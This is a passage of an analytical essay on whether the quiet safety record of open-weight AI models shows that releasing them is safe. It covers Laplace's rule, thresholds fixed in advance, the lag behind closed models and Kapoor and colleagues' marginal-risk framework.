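The 2023 warnings about biology had a different weakness. Researchers had found that open models could produce accurate information about dangerous pathogens, but Kapoor and colleagues replied that the same information was on the internet. They cited two studies in which language models did not significantly increase people's access to the information needed for a biological attack. They also noted that information might not be the main obstacle to an attack.

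The sceptics are right that these failures should make people less confident in the next warning. Laplace's rule of succession gives a very crude estimate of how confident to be. After s successes in n attempts, it puts the chance of success on the next attempt at (s + 1) / (n + 2). If the warnings about GPT-2 and about GPT-4-level models count as two failures, the next warning has a one-in-four chance of being correct. That is low, but most people would not ignore that chance of a catastrophe.

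The rule is wrong to treat all warnings alike. Some early warnings were wrong about what was holding attackers back. If the hard part of propaganda is finding people who will believe it, a model that writes better text won't change much, and a much stronger model may not either. In contrast, the difficulty of writing exploits did hold attackers back. Testers have also now directly measured how well models can write exploits, whereas much of the concern about GPT-2 was speculation about how people might use it.

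Measuring a dangerous ability in a model doesn't show that the model has caused harm. Lambert found little public sign of attacks in the weeks after GLM-5.3's release, which slightly supports the sceptics.

### Thresholds that keep moving

A sceptic could be suspicious of the list of levels in the exposure table, because each time open-weight models reach a supposedly dangerous level and nothing terrible happens, worried people can name a higher one. AI Frontiers makes a related complaint that laws use arbitrary thresholds and that many restrictions rest on speculative projections.

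Part of this complaint is fair. A prediction that nobody can test deserves little weight, and worried people have seldom said in advance how long a period without catastrophe would change their minds. But some of the thresholds were not predictions of catastrophe. Anthropic strengthened its safeguards for Claude Opus 4 as a precaution, so a year without catastrophe after open-weight models reached a similar level of general capability doesn't show that the company was wrong.

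The remedy is to fix the threshold and the expected rate beforehand. Someone who expects one severe event a year above a given level should think again after three clean years, because the chance of such a run would then be only 5%. Counting from the dates in the exposure table, three years will have passed by:

- July 2028 for the level of Claude Opus 4
- January to April 2029 for the level of ChatGPT Agent
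- late August 2029 for Mythos Preview's level in exploit building

At a rate of one event every five years, the same test would take 15 years, and the earliest of these dates would be July 2040. Any preparation time or failure to trace attacks would push the dates back. Worried people would have to accept that the evidence counts against them if no event has occurred by a definite date, and sceptics would have to stop treating a few quiet months as a refutation.

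### A record that is always behind

A lag of only a few months seems to help the sceptics, because the safety record soon covers any capability level that closed models have reached. Lambert, who strongly supports open models, wrote in February 2026 that the gap was holding steady at about six months. He expected the best open models to keep trailing by six to nine months.

This is right for any fixed level. For a given capability:

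open-weight exposure = time since closed models reached it − lag

By December 2027, models with roughly Mythos Preview's ability to build exploits will have been downloadable for 15 months. The chance of no severe event in that time is 28% if such events happen once a year on average, and 78% if they happen once every five years. A clean record would therefore be only modestly reassuring.

A clean safety record would also reassure us only about an older level of capability. If open-weight models lag by six to nine months at release, one that has been public for a year trails the frontier by 18 to 21 months. The best ECI score has been rising by about 14 points a year, so that lag amounts to 21 to 25 points. The record can eventually cover the capability level of each closed model without ever covering that of the newest one.

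AI Frontiers concedes that the risks at the frontier may be "novel and unfamiliar", while the risks of models behind it are increasingly well understood. Its main proposal is nevertheless to permit frontier open models by default, possibly with a requirement for outside testing before release.

Closed models also provide some evidence about safety, because people use each new level of capability there first. That evidence only partly applies to open-weight models. If nobody uses a closed model to attack a hospital, the reason may be its filters, account bans or user vetting, none of which come with downloaded weights. UK AISI therefore describes the lag between closed and open models as time for defenders to prepare.

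Publishing weights is also irreversible, so the risk continues indefinitely. At a rate of 0.2 severe events a year, the chance of at least one is about 5% in the first three months and 86% within ten years. Early months without a severe event therefore cover only a small part of the period that matters, unless defences improve enough to lower the rate.

### Marginal risk

The sceptics' best argument is that criminals already have search engines, textbooks, ordinary hacking tools and closed models. They say what matters is the marginal risk, meaning how much danger an open-weight model adds beyond everything else people can use.

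Kapoor and colleagues set out six steps for assessing this:

1. Identify the threat, including who would carry it out and how.
2. Estimate the existing risk without open models.
3. Describe the existing defences.
4. Look for evidence that open models add to the risk.
5. Consider how easily defenders could respond to the added risk.
6. State the uncertainties and assumptions.

They applied these steps to seven earlier studies of misuse, on subjects from phishing to biological weapons, and found six incomplete. Those six had not established that open models made things worse, though their conclusions could still be correct.

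The researchers then worked through two cases themselves. They found considerable marginal risk from fake sexual images, because a fine-tuned model let non-experts target a particular person far more easily than Photoshop had. They found low marginal risk from automated searches for software flaws, because attackers already had free tools, defenders could use the same models, and the researchers knew of no malicious user who had succeeded with an open model.

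That second finding was reasonable in February 2024, but it would hold only as long as defenders kept better access to the best tools and better models did not dramatically change the balance between attack and defence. GLM-5.3 makes both conditions less certain. It can turn a published fix into a working exploit before users have installed the update. This is a different task from finding flaws, and older free tools did not do it by themselves.

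Biology may be worse for defenders. In Anthropic's statement on open weights, Dario Amodei worries that a capable model could help someone quickly turn a virus into a weapon with widely available materials, while defending against it would take years. If he is right, giving everyone the same model would help attackers more than defenders.

The choice of baseline also matters, as OpenAI's researchers warned when they compared gpt-oss with other open-weight models. If each of ten releases raised the rate of attacks by only 10% over the level before it, the final rate would be 2.6 times the original.

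Judging open-weight models by the risk they add also makes the clean record less useful to sceptics, because a change in risk is hard to detect from rare events. Suppose that without AI there would be one catastrophic biological attack every 50 years, and that open-weight models had doubled the rate since Llama 2. The chance of no attack in those 3.4 years would have been 93% without the models and 87% with them. Counting attacks could not distinguish between these two cases, but an uplift trial could, without waiting for anyone to misuse a model.

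Tse and colleagues wrote in November 2026 that most evaluations don't systematically compare open-weight models with existing tools and closed models. They agree with Kapoor and colleagues that a model adds little risk if it only repeats cheap, available capabilities. But they warn that a comparison made on release day doesn't establish how much harm the model will do, because people can fine-tune it afterwards. They propose conditions that would trigger a new assessment.

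Kapoor and colleagues acknowledge that their framework covers only known types of misuse, doesn't weigh the benefits of a release against the risks, and leaves out AI takeover. A finding of low marginal risk therefore supports the misuse form of the argument from the record, but only for the models and threats that someone has assessed, and it doesn't strengthen or weaken the misalignment form.
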